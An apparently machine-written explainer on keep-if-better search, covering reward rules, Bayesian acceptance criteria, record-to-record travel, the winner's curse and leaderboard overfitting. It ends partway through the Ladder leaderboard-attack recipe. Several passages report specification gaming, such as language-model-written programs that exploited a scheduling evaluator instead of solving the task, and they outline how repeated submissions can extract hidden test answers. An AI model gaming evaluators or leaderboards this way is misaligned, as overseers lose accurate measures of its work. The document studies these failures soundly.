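# How scoring against the best result so far affects search and invites gaming

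## Scoring against the best result so far

When a search is scored against the best result so far, a new attempt counts as progress only if it beats every earlier attempt on a fixed measurement. For example, an engineer trying to speed up a program makes a change, times the program, and keeps the change if the time has dropped. Optimisation algorithms repeat that step thousands or millions of times. AI agents use the same method when they run machine-learning experiments unattended, and researchers apply a looser version when they ask whether a paper improves on the best published number.

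The fixed measurement is the *metric*. It might be a program's running time, the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, or the size of a compressed file. A *candidate* is anything the searcher can submit for measurement, and the *evaluator* is the program or procedure that computes its score. The best score so far is the *record*, and the candidate that holds it is the *incumbent*. If f stands for a new candidate's score and f* for the record, and higher is better, the whole search fits in five lines:

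1. Measure a starting candidate. It is the incumbent, and its score is f*.
2. Propose a new candidate, often by changing the incumbent.
3. Measure its score f.
4. If f > f*, make it the incumbent and set f* = f. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to line 2 until time or money runs out.

Line 4 is the *keep-if-better rule*. It checks only whether the new score beats the record, so a near miss and a crash both leave the incumbent unchanged. Versions used in practice often require a minimum improvement. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that edit model-training code, describes a loop that typically keeps an edit only if the metric improves by more than a noise threshold. The Ladder mechanism for running leaderboards uses the same precaution.

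### Three ways to pay for a candidate

The loop determines what to keep. Many searches also have to reward each attempt, either with a prize for a competitor or with a number that a learning program adjusts itself to increase. There are three simple ways to set the reward.

- Pay the score: f.
- Pay the gain: max(f − f*, 0), which is the size of the improvement, or zero if there is none.
- Pay a flat bonus: 1 if f > f*, otherwise 0.

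Once the candidates have been scored, the three reward rules rank them similarly. Suppose the record is 100 and three candidates score 99, 101 and 110. Rewarding the score gives 99, 101 and 110, rewarding the gain over the record gives 0, 1 and 10, and a flat bonus for beating the record gives 0, 1 and 1. The gaps between rewards change and the flat bonus ties the top two candidates, but no rule ranks a lower-scoring candidate above a higher-scoring one.

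The order does change when the searcher has to choose what to try before knowing how it will score. Suppose the record is 100 and the budget covers one of these three (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Possible scores | Average score | Average gain | Chance of the flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe copy | 99 for certain | 99 | 0 | 0% |
| Small tweak | 102 or 90, at even odds | 96 | 1 | 50% |
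| Bold redesign | 130 one time in ten, otherwise 60 | 67 | 3 | 10% |

A searcher who wants the highest average reward picks the safe copy if the reward is the score itself, the bold redesign if it is the gain over the record, and the small tweak if it is a flat bonus for beating the record. But if the redesign reached 130 only one time in fifty, its average gain would drop to 0.6, and the tweak would have the higher average reward under both the gain and the flat bonus.

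Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, encountered the weakness of using the score itself as the reward when they trained a language model on one open problem at a time. They define a discovery as any score above the best known one, and consider it more significant when the gap is larger. In one of their examples, the record running time for a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, is 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 could take a breakthrough, yet a reward equal to the inverse of the running time rises by only about 5%. They also warn that a model trained for a high average score may settle on safe attempts. They changed the training objective to give the best attempts more weight than typical ones, rather than rewarding the gain over the best known score.

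The Hutter Prize pays entrants for their gain over the best result so far. Under the rules in its *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, an entrant who compresses a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia x% better than the current record receives x% of €500,000. One entry, *fx2-cmix*, reduced the total size from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128, an improvement of just under 1.6%, worth about €7,900 under the formula. The organisers reset the formula after each award, so the next gain is measured from the new record. According to the prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the smallest claim is €5,000, so an improvement of less than 1% earns nothing.

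Designers of optimisation software combine these forms in different ways. In *Learning to Orchestrate Evolutionary Search* (2026), the reward for the learning program that steers the search is the gain over the previous generation's best, plus a bonus for keeping the candidates varied and minus a penalty for each generation without progress. In *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic* (2026), the program that rebuilds partly dismantled solutions receives the highest fixed reward for beating the best solution so far and a smaller fixed reward for improving only on the solution it started from.

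*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Selection* (2024) offers a little direct evidence on whether the choice of reward matters. In its experiments, a program learned to switch between three optimisation algorithms on eleven classes of test problem, under several rewards. In every class, rewarding the size of each improvement did at least as well as giving a flat bonus for any improvement. Restricting the bonus to improvements above 2.5% did worse than the flat bonus in six classes and better in one. But the differences are small. On one class, the three schemes reduced the objective value by 85.8%, 85.5% and 84.0%. The researchers tested each scheme for significance only against their own preferred reward, which also rewards speed.

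### Where the rule occurs

The oldest use of the rule is as an acceptance step in algorithms. For example, a program looking for a short round trip through thirty cities might swap two cities in the order of travel, add up the distances, and keep the new order if the trip is shorter. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, and they use *elitist* for the wider family of methods that never drop their best candidate.

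The rule also appears as an instruction to an AI agent. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes the pattern as proposing changes to machine-learning code, running full training jobs, and keeping the changes that improve the metric. The best-known example is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements (Kahn, 2026, "The Karpathy Loop"). Others have imitated it. In *TDAD* (2026), for example, an agent made one change at a time to a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing software. The loop discarded any change that failed the unit tests. If a change passed, the loop scored the tool on 5 to 25 programming tasks, saved any new best version, and rolled back anything worse. It also kept changes that left the score the same, which the strict rule would discard, to allow some exploration. Over 15 rounds it accepted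 four changes.

Among people, the rule works as a social standard. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks entries on one metric, and researchers call its top result the *state of the art*, or SOTA. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls competitive leaderboard climbing the main way machine learning has advanced. No formal rule discards papers that fall short of the record, but reviewers can come close to doing so. *Reviewing Advice* (2021), from the organisers of ACL-IJCNLP, a large conference on language technology, reports that some reviewers at earlier meetings gave low scores to any system that failed to reach the state of the art. The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* describes the same habit as a shortcut for overworked reviewers, who judge whether a paper makes a contribution by whether it sets a record.

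Both complaints are based on experience, not a count of reviews. They were serious enough that ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review service for the field's main conferences, now lists failure to beat the latest record among the common faulty reasons for criticizing a paper. Under its guidelines, a record is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, since a paper might instead offer a method that is more efficient or easier to interpret.

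### Trying near the incumbent, or far from it

The keep-if-better rule applies to line 4 of the loop. How line 2 generates new candidates is a separate choice. *Exploitation* means trying small variations on what already scores well, such as swapping two cities in the shortest trip found so far. *Exploration* means trying candidates unlike the best result so far, such as a new route around the other side of the mountains. The scores of these candidates are uncertain and often worse at first.

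Exploitation alone can end at a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. The thirty-city trip is at a local optimum when every single swap makes it longer but reordering six cities at once would make it shorter. A program that makes one swap at a time cannot reach the shorter trip under the keep-if-better rule, because it would first have to accept a longer one. Line 4 doesn't limit the size of a change, so a program that sometimes reorders six cities at once can reach it, as long as a single reordering produces a shorter trip.

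The choice of starting point matters for the same reason. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that showing a language model the record-holding solution may keep it too close to that approach and away from very different ones that would eventually do better. But a model that starts from nothing may find a promising direction and never work it out fully. A common compromise is to store many past attempts and restart mostly from good ones, but occasionally from a poor one.

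### Luck, overfitting and gaming

A record score can misrepresent how good the candidate that holds it is, depending largely on which data the evaluator used. The *selection set* is the data on which the search scores candidates when deciding what to keep. A *held-out score* comes from data that played no part in the search. Suppose a team tries 500 ways of wording a question to a chatbot and keeps the one that does best on a selection set of 200 exam questions. If the winning wording raises accuracy from 75% to 81% on those questions, but only from 75% to 76% on a thousand others, then five of the six points are *overfitting*, meaning gains on the selection set that do not carry over to other data.

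Test data can become a selection set without anyone intending it. According to the Max Planck essay, statistical doctrine was to keep test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Once thousands of people use the same public test set to choose which methods to pursue, the field as a whole is selecting methods based on it.

Luck can also inflate the best score, even when the data has no flaws. Scores vary from run to run, and a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep one that was too high by chance. If twenty candidates are all worth exactly 70, and the evaluator's scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2, the best of the twenty scores will average about 73.7. Statisticians call this overstatement the *winner's curse*. Small evaluations make it worse because each task has a larger effect on the score. In a loop like the one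 in *TDAD*, one extra solved task moves the score by 4 percentage points when there are 25 tasks, and by 20 when there are five.

*Gaming* means raising the measured score without achieving what the metric was meant to measure. It need not be deliberate. The Hutter Prize organisers forbid decompressors that secretly receive outside information, because a program that fetched the Wikipedia file from elsewhere would be tiny but would compress nothing. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), researchers inspected programs that a language model had written for a cloud-scheduling task and found that some of the highest-scoring ones exploited the evaluator instead of solving the scheduling problem. The best legitimate solutions scored clearly lower, so the researchers discarded every program that scored above a cut-off. A plain keep-if-better loop would have made one of the exploiting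 programs the incumbent.

Lucky, overfitted and gamed scores need different checks. A lucky score tends to fall when the evaluator measures the same candidate again on the same data. An overfitted score can stay high through any number of repeats and fall only on new data. A gamed score may stay high in both tests if the same exploitable evaluator does the scoring, in which case somebody has to look at what the candidate does.

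Gaps between selection scores and held-out scores often reflect both overfitting and differences between the tests. He et al. found that after 300 rounds of automated code editing, the average gain on the loop's own metric was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on held-out tests. Part of that gap is surely overfitting. But they deliberately chose held-out tests that differ in kind from the selection set. For instance, they judged a model tuned on school arithmetic problems partly by its answers to science questions, where even a real gain in arithmetic would shrink.

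### Why people use the rule anyway

The rule needs only one stored candidate, one stored number and one comparison per attempt, and a person can leave it running overnight. Everyone knows before the attempt what will count as success. The result is also hard to dispute. The Hutter Prize organisers, for example, run the entrant's program on their own machines and count bytes, so neither side has to debate whether the idea behind it was good.

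Its other advantage is that the search never loses ground on the measured score, because it keeps the best candidate however bad later proposals are. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, 2020) explains that an algorithm that can drop its best candidate may lose good solutions, and that one that does so too often has trouble reaching good solutions at all. Practitioners still use such algorithms frequently, and often say they do so in the hope of escaping local optima.

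## What search theory says about rewarding only improvement

A searcher who chooses a candidate before measuring it needs a forecast of its score and an estimate of the forecast's likely error. Bayesian optimisation is the branch of search theory that calculates both. Engineers have used it since the 1960s to design systems, according to Peter Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), and it later spread to laboratory experiments in materials and drug research and to tuning machine-learning programs. A single measurement in these fields can take hours or cost a lot of money, so it is worth calculating which one to make next.

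### Two ways to value an untested candidate

The method fits a statistical model to the candidates measured so far. For every untested candidate, the model gives a predicted score and a standard error, which is small near measured candidates and larger far from them. A formula combines the two numbers into one value. The searcher measures the candidate with the highest value, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

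Always picking the candidate with the best predicted score tends to fail. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) illustrate this with a model fitted to five points on a curve, where lower is better. The model's predicted minimum, at x = 2.8, is almost exactly at a local optimum, so measuring there, refitting and repeating only locates that optimum more precisely. In their view, always measuring where the model is least certain is no better, because it puts all the effort into exploration.

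The two classic formulas therefore use a candidate's predicted score μ, the standard error s of that prediction, and the record f*, with higher scores better. The model treats the unknown score Y as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then z = (μ − f*)/s is how many standard errors the prediction lies above the record, and it is negative if the prediction lies below.

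*Probability of improvement*, which Harold Kushner proposed in 1964, is the chance that Y exceeds f*:

PI = Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This is also the average reward under a flat bonus of 1 for any new record.

*Expected improvement* is the average of the gain, max(Y − f*, 0). Jonas Mockus and colleagues developed it in the Soviet Union, according to SMT's *Efficient Global Optimization (EGO)*, a page of software documentation, and Jones and his co-authors later built a widely used algorithm around it. To derive the formula, write Y as μ + sU, where U is a standard normal variable. The candidate beats the record when U is above −z, and its gain is then (μ − f*) + sU. The fixed part of the gain, μ − f*, counts with probability Φ(z). The variable part averages s times the integral of uφ(u) from −z upwards, where φ is the height of the bell curve,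 and that integral equals φ(z). The sum is

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + sφ(z)

Suppose the record is 1.00 and the searcher can measure one of two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard error | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.005 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.040 |

For A, z is 0.5, so the expected improvement is 0.005 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 0.35, or about 0.007. For B, z is −0.5, so the expected improvement is −0.10 × 0.31 + 0.20 × 0.35, or about 0.04. A is more than twice as likely as B to improve on the best result so far, but B's expected improvement is almost six times as large.

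The criteria conflict because uncertainty affects them differently. Jones and colleagues show that expected improvement always rises with the standard error. Probability of improvement rises with the standard error only when the prediction is below the record. If A's standard error doubled to 0.02, its chance of setting a record would fall from 69% to 60%, while its expected improvement would rise from 0.007 to 0.011.

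Expected improvement isn't always highest at distant points. On the five-point curve, it had one peak at the local optimum and another at x = 8.3, in a region with few measurements. The peak at the local optimum was higher, so the next measurement went there. Expected improvement was then highest at x = 8.8, so the search moved across the curve.

Both formulas depend on realistic standard errors. When Jones and colleagues fitted their model to 21 points of a difficult test function, one prediction missed by about four standard errors, so they had to model the logarithm of the scores instead. If the standard errors for distant candidates are too small, the expected improvement of those candidates shrinks towards zero and the search stays near the best result so far.

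### Why a flat bonus favours small steps

Under a flat bonus, the most attractive candidate is often one that barely differs from the incumbent. Suppose the model predicts that scores rise in some direction. For a short step of length h, the predicted gain is about g × h, where g is the estimated slope, and the standard error is about u × h, where u is the uncertainty about the slope. Their ratio is z = g/u, which doesn't depend on h. If the slope is twice its uncertainty, the step has a 98% chance of setting a record, however short it is. Expected improvement, however, is proportional to h, so halving the step halves it. Over longer distances, the slope predicts scores less accurately and the chance of a record usually drops, so a searcher on a flat bonus has good reason to stay close to the incumbent.

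Repeated bonuses add to the effect. A searcher who already knows how to raise the record from 1.00 to 1.10 can submit the improvement in ten steps of 0.01 and collect ten bonuses instead of one. Rewarding the size of the gain removes this incentive, because the gains over a whole search always add up to the final record minus the starting record. Some investment managers are paid in roughly this way, with a share of any rise above a fund's previous high. The Hutter Prize also comes close, but it measures each gain as a percentage of the current record, so two successive reductions of 5% earn 10% of the fund, while one entry with the same total effect earns 9.75%.

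A required margin changes the choice between A and B. If a candidate has to beat the record by at least m, its chance of earning the bonus is Φ((μ − f* − m)/s):

| Required margin | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 7% | 27% |
| 0.05 | Almost 0% | 23% |

The preference switches at a margin of about 0.0105, roughly 1% of the record. With a very large margin, the formula ranks the most uncertain candidate highest, almost regardless of its predicted score, and the search becomes nearly pure exploration. Expected improvement doesn't require the searcher to choose a margin, because it adds up the chance of beating the record by at least m over every m from zero upwards.

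In the loops that AI agents run, a margin is usually meant instead to keep lucky measurements out of the record. But when the search keeps only edits that clear the margin, the margin can also block real progress. If the margin is 0.01 and each available edit adds 0.004, the loop discards every edit, although three of them together would have passed.

### When ties count as failures

The same problem occurs on any *plateau*, a stretch of candidates with equal scores. Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, prove that accepting ties can greatly help or hurt a search. They study the simplest evolutionary algorithm, which stores one string of bits, makes a child by flipping bits at random, and replaces the parent if the child scores at least as well. A strict version replaces the parent only if the child scores higher. On one test function they constructed, the version that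 accepts ties finds the optimum in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length, while the strict version needs exponential time. On a second function, the results are reversed.

A small function shows how rejecting ties can do so much damage. Score strings of n bits as follows:

- The string of all ones scores 2n.
- Any string of ones followed by zeros, such as 11000, scores n. The string of all zeros counts too.
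- Every other string scores the number of zeros in it.

Either version of the algorithm quickly reaches the string of all zeros or one close to it. From there, a path of strings with equal scores (10000, 11000, 11100 and so on) leads to the optimum. If each bit flips with probability 1/n, the tolerant version drifts back and forth along the path and reaches the end in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. For n = 20, that is about 9,100 steps from all zeros. The strict version can't move along the path, so from all zeros it has to flip all twenty bits at once, which happens about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

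Drifting can also hurt, so the strict version can win. If a plateau has a rare improvement near its entrance and a trap at its far end, the strict search will stay near the entrance and eventually find the improvement. A search that accepts ties may drift into the trap first.

These functions were built to separate the two rules, so the difference may be much smaller on an ordinary problem. But ties are common when the metric is coarse. For example, an evaluator that counts solved tasks out of 25 can give only 26 different scores.

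Jansen and Wegener also prove that the usual measures of progress per step fail to describe how these algorithms behave over a whole run. Expected improvement is limited in a related way. SMT describes it as myopic, because it values a measurement only by the record that measurement might set. The formula gives no value to a candidate that sets no record but leads to a better region.

### Accepting candidates slightly below the record

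In *New optimization heuristics. The great deluge algorithm and the record-to-record travel* (1993), Gunter Dueck introduced a rule that lets a search cross such regions. *Record-to-record travel* separates the candidate the search is currently changing from the incumbent. When higher scores are better, each round works as follows:

1. Make a small random change to the current candidate.
2. If the new score is at least f* − d, move to the new candidate. Otherwise stay.
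3. If the new score beats f*, store the new candidate as the incumbent and update f*.

The allowance d is fixed. With d = 0, the rule becomes the keep-if-better rule with ties allowed. With a larger d, the search can move to any candidate that scores within d of the record, and the limit tightens each time the record improves. Because the limit depends on the record, a series of small losses can't add up to more than d. A rule that allowed a loss of d compared with the current candidate would let the score fall further at every step.

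Suppose the shortest round trip found so far is 1,000 km, and the only way to reach a 990 km trip is through a 1,008 km trip and then a 1,012 km trip. The keep-if-better rule rejects the 1,008 km trip, so the search stays at 1,000 km. If the rule instead accepts trips up to 15 km longer than the best so far, the search can reach the 990 km trip, although it still has to find the right changes by chance. An allowance of 10 km is too small because it rules out the 1,012 km trip.

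Dueck tried the rule on trips through 442 and 532 cities. *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability* (Seitz, Alava and Orponen, 2005) reports that few people used the rule in the following years, but that it was surprisingly powerful on a logic puzzle. The program has to set variables to true or false so that every clause, a condition on three of the variables, holds. It changes one variable at a time, always from a clause that currently fails. Puzzles get harder as the number of clauses per variable rises. With an allowance of 5 failed clauses, solution time grew in proportion to puzzle size for puzzles with up to about 4.12 clauses per variable. An allowance of 9 extended that range to 4.2 and an allowance of 11 extended it further, though a larger allowance increased the time per variable.

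Their explanation for why greedy search gets stuck applies beyond this puzzle. Many clauses hold for more than one reason, which leaves slack for later changes. A search that reduces the number of failed clauses too greedily uses up this slack early and then can't repair the last few failures with local changes. The researchers observed this in a related algorithm that randomly accepts some worse moves, when they set it to accept too few.

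In the broadest comparison, *A comparison of acceptance criteria for the adaptive large neighbourhood search metaheuristic*, Santini, Ropke and Hvattum (2018) tested a range of acceptance rules in a method that repeatedly takes apart and rebuilds part of a solution. The best group included versions of record-to-record travel and of simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates with a probability that falls over time. No other rule consistently beat one version of record-to-record travel. *Coupled Routing and Charge Schedule Optimization of Electrified Delivery Truck Fleets* (2026) cites that finding as the reason for using record-to-record travel to plan routes for electric trucks.

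Another way to relax the rule is to compare a new candidate with an older score. Late acceptance hill climbing keeps a list of recent candidates' scores and accepts a new candidate if it beats the oldest entry. But *Diversified Late Acceptance Search* (Namazi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2018) points out that this method can still end up behaving like ordinary hill climbing. Their version changes the rules for accepting candidates and updating the list to keep its scores more varied, and it found better solutions in fewer steps on two standard families of problems.

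Accepting worse candidates doesn't always help. *Iterated Local Search* (2001) compares acceptance rules in a program that searches for short round trips. The program makes a random change to a trip, shortens the result with smaller changes until none helps, and then decides whether to keep it. The table below shows how much longer the program's trips were than the shortest possible trip, averaged over ten runs of 120 seconds each.

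| Cities | Fresh random starts | Keep every result | Keep only better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 442 | 0.83% | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| 1,173 | 3.12% | 1.63% | 0.40% |
| 3,038 | 4.21% | 2.62% | 0.47% |

Keeping only better results worked at least as well as accepting any result, however bad, on all eleven problems. The runs were short and did not test a small allowance for worse results like Dueck's, so they provide little evidence about one. They do show that the keep-if-better rule can work well when each proposal jumps out of the current local optimum and is then improved before the comparison.

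### The case for risk

Record scoring can also encourage gambles. If only the best result counts, a score far below the record is no worse for the searcher than a near miss. The possible gain has no such limit, so a wide spread of outcomes is an advantage, as with candidate B. By contrast, when a system will do the same job thousands of times, every bad result does damage, so the average matters.

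Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover, the method they published in January 2026, on this argument. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward, because the goal is a good model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues want one record-setting solution, so they don't mind if the model's typical attempt is poor. A model trained for average reward can raise it by repeating an approach that reliably scores well. Risky attempts that fail lower the average, so training makes risky attempts rarer, including those that might have led to a discovery. This is the collapse to safe actions that they warn about.

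Their replacement for the average is

J = log E[exp(βR)]

R is the reward of one attempt, E is the average over the model's attempts from a given starting point, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly high rewards count. When β is close to zero, J divided by β is close to the ordinary average. As β grows, this ratio approaches the highest reward the model can produce. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the ratio equals μ + βs²/2, so it increases with spread. In the example with A and B, B's greater spread outweighs its lower average once β exceeds about 5.3.

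The objective weights attempts during training. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Training on average reward makes the best attempt more likely and the worst less likely, with no adjustment for the middle one. With β = 2, this objective adjusts the three by −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the middle attempt is also made less likely. The formula does not include the record, so an attempt that is much better than others from the same starting point gets a large weight even if it is still far from the best known solution.

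No single β worked well across tasks. A large value made training unstable early, and a small one left almost no signal late in the search, when improvements were tiny. The researchers therefore adjust β for each starting point. They also choose the starting points from stored attempts, ranking each attempt by the best result it has led to, with a bonus if the search has rarely used it.

They ran the method on an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts, at a cost of around $500 per problem. These are some of their results:

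| Problem | Better scores are | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip program, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets | Higher | 566,997 | 567,062 |
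| Removing noise from single-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The method set records on most of the problems, but not on the second inequality or on another graphics-chip competition, where its best programs were no faster than the top human entry. Some of the success had little to do with the objective. On the Erdős problem, drawing 25,600 attempts from the untrained model gave 0.380906, which also beat the earlier record.

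A better test of the argument is an experiment on the graphics-chip problem that changed one component at a time. The full method's best program took 1,203 microseconds on the researchers' own evaluator. With average reward as the objective, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than the 2,061 they got with no training. With a constant β, it took 1,484. The objective made a large difference, but reusing earlier solutions made a larger one. Without reuse, the best program under the same risk-favouring objective took 5,274 microseconds.

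The experiment covers one problem, with a single best result for each variant, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning could have helped the weaker variants. They also report slower progress under average reward, which fits a collapse to safe attempts but could have other causes.

### What a large β can neglect

An objective that favours the highest scores can still neglect exploration, as *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) objected in October. A large β concentrates training on whatever scores best now. A different approach may score poorly in its first version and still have more room for refinement, but the model will produce fewer and fewer attempts of that kind, so nobody finds out how well it could score. The middle attempt in the example above could be one such attempt. The objective favours B because it has a real chance of a high score today despite its low average,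 but suppresses an approach that needs five rounds of work before it scores well.

Their remedy is to add a second reward. A small auxiliary model learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each piece of text it writes. The language model gets a bonus where the prediction is poor, but only at points where it departed from its own most likely choice. The weight of the bonus declines during training. Novelty search, an older method, goes further and rewards candidates only for being different.

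Feng and colleagues compared the method with TTT-Discover's objective under otherwise identical training, using three sizes of the Qwen3 language model and averaging three runs. The curiosity bonus improved the average on five of six mathematical problems at every size and tied on the sixth. Most gains were small. On the Erdős problem, for example, the largest model's average improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880. The exception was a problem about matrices, where the largest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928, though the two smaller models gained only 3% to 4%.

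The evidence for the objection is weaker than it looks. The experiment added a bonus and left the rule for setting β unchanged, so it doesn't show that a large β caused the neglect. The researchers also chose the bonus strength separately for most problems, after seeing which setting did best on them with the mid-sized model, and this may have inflated the gains. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some problems. They found more variety among the model's programs, but their measure compares features such as length and the characters used, and they note that it can't show whether the underlying ideas differ.

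### When record scoring favours small steps, and when it favours risk

A flat bonus favours small steps only while near-certain gains remain close to the best solution so far. Once the search has used up those gains, the same bonus can favour riskier steps. If A's predicted score were 0.99 instead of 1.005, its chance of setting a record would be 16%, about half of B's. A searcher at a local optimum has no small improvements left nearby, so it can earn a bonus only by looking further away.

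The number of attempts behind each reward also matters. Suppose A and B are two ways of generating candidates, and the searcher draws ten independent candidates before the best is assessed. The chance of at least one record is over 99.9% with A and 97.5% with B, so a flat bonus for the whole batch barely distinguishes them. The best of the ten averages 1.02 with A and 1.21 with B, so rewarding the gain strongly favours B. A flat bonus does too if candidates must beat the record by even a modest margin.

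The riskier candidate is not always the better choice. B's expected improvement is 5.7 times A's, but if a candidate like B takes ten times as long to build and measure, A offers the larger expected gain per hour. A is also the better choice for a searcher who bears the consequences of every attempt, such as a company that tests changes on paying customers.

All of this concerns only the next reward. When a better solution takes several steps and the early ones score below the record, the acceptance rule matters more than the reward. A loop that makes small edits can reach that solution only with an occasional larger jump, an allowance like Dueck's for scores below the record, or a store of past candidates to return to. Increasing the final reward doesn't change this.

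## How luck gets into a record

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program, none of which makes it better or worse, and the evaluator's scores vary slightly by chance. The first score is a record by default. The second beats it half the time, because either of two equally good candidates is as likely to come out ahead. The third has one chance in three of being the best so far, and the n-th has one chance in n. The expected number of records among k candidates is therefore

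1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k

For k = 100, the sum is about 5.2. That count includes the starting score, so the log will contain about four "improvements" on average, even though the program never improved. The log has only a 1% chance of containing none, because the first score would have to be the highest of all 100.

The sum doesn't depend on how noisy the evaluator is. Sabhapandit's lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) derive the same result for any continuous distribution of scores. More noise makes false improvements larger but not more frequent. The number of records also varies a lot by chance. For 100 candidates its standard deviation is about 1.9, so seven records would be unremarkable.

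These false records become rarer as the search goes on. The first ten candidates produce 2.9 of them on average, and the next ninety only 2.3. At any point, there is an even chance that the number of attempts will more than double before the next record. A log of results that differ only by luck therefore looks like a search that made quick early gains and then ran into diminishing returns.

The sum gives a rough check on a real log. Karpathy's autoresearch agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. If all 700 candidates had been equally good, luck would have produced about six new records after the first, on average. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain all 20 improvements, but the comparison can't show which of them were real.

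### How far the best score drifts

Luck also inflates the record. A model that would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly will score a little above or below 80% on a test of 1,000 of them. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. If 16 such models take the test and their errors are unrelated, the best score will average 1.77 standard errors, or about 2.2 points, above 80%.

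| Equally good candidates | Expected records | Expected excess of the best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.4 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 4.9 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, k. For normally distributed noise, Sabhapandit shows that it approaches √(2 ln k) standard deviations when k is very large. It falls faster with more data, halving when the number of questions quadruples.

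An inflated record also makes real progress harder to recognise. If the record is 82.2% and the incumbent's true accuracy is 80%, a new model with a true accuracy of 81% has about one chance in six of beating the record, so the keep-if-better rule would probably discard the better model. Rescoring the incumbent on the same 1,000 questions wouldn't help, because the luck here comes from which questions are in the test.

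### When candidates make the same mistakes

Most searches compare similar candidates, such as versions of one model, and the drift is smaller because these tend to fail on the same questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) models each score in such a family as the sum of a part that all the versions share and a part of its own. A lucky set of questions raises the shared part for every version, so choosing the best version can exploit only the separate parts. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gap between the best and average scores is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the 2.2 points in the example become 0.7.

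But the expected number of records stays the same as long as no version has an advantage and ties are rare, because each version is still equally likely to be the best so far. A log of near-identical candidates can therefore contain just as many false improvements, though they are smaller.

It is hard to say how correlated the models in a family are. Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 among several versions of the Qwen2.5 language model when they pooled all the questions from two tests. But the leaderboard they were studying weights its tests equally when it averages their scores, so a small test adds more noise than a large one. Scores computed that way had a correlation of 0.46, which would leave 1.6 of the 2.2 points. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole school subjects in the larger test instead of single questions.

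The correlation matters most when a company tests many versions privately and publishes the best. Yang and Chen use 27 versions as their reference case because Meta reportedly tested that many before releasing Llama 4. Testing 27 related versions raises the margin needed for a convincing lead by the same amount as testing 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on the correlation.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on real leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, which scores AI systems on 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew about 270 of the tasks at random, with replacement, and ranked all 173 systems again. Each time, they measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the average excess down to estimate it for a 500-task test. They concluded that the top score of 79.2%, which two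 systems shared, was about 0.9 points too high. If all 173 systems had been equally good, with unrelated errors, the excess would have been nearly five points. It was much smaller because most systems were clearly weaker than the leaders and many failed on the same tasks.

Even 0.9 points is large compared with the increases in the record. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. Some of those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous record was also inflated and the old and new record holders attempted the same tasks. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each test's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

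### When the search learns from its scores

If all k candidates are fixed before anyone sees a score, the largest error among them on n test items is of order √(log k / n), so the error stays limited even after a huge number of attempts. But a searcher normally uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, so each new candidate can draw on what those scores reveal about the hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a searcher can extract this way. Imagine a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a leaderboard that returns the score of every submission. The attacker doesn't need to read the questions:

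1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the combined list.

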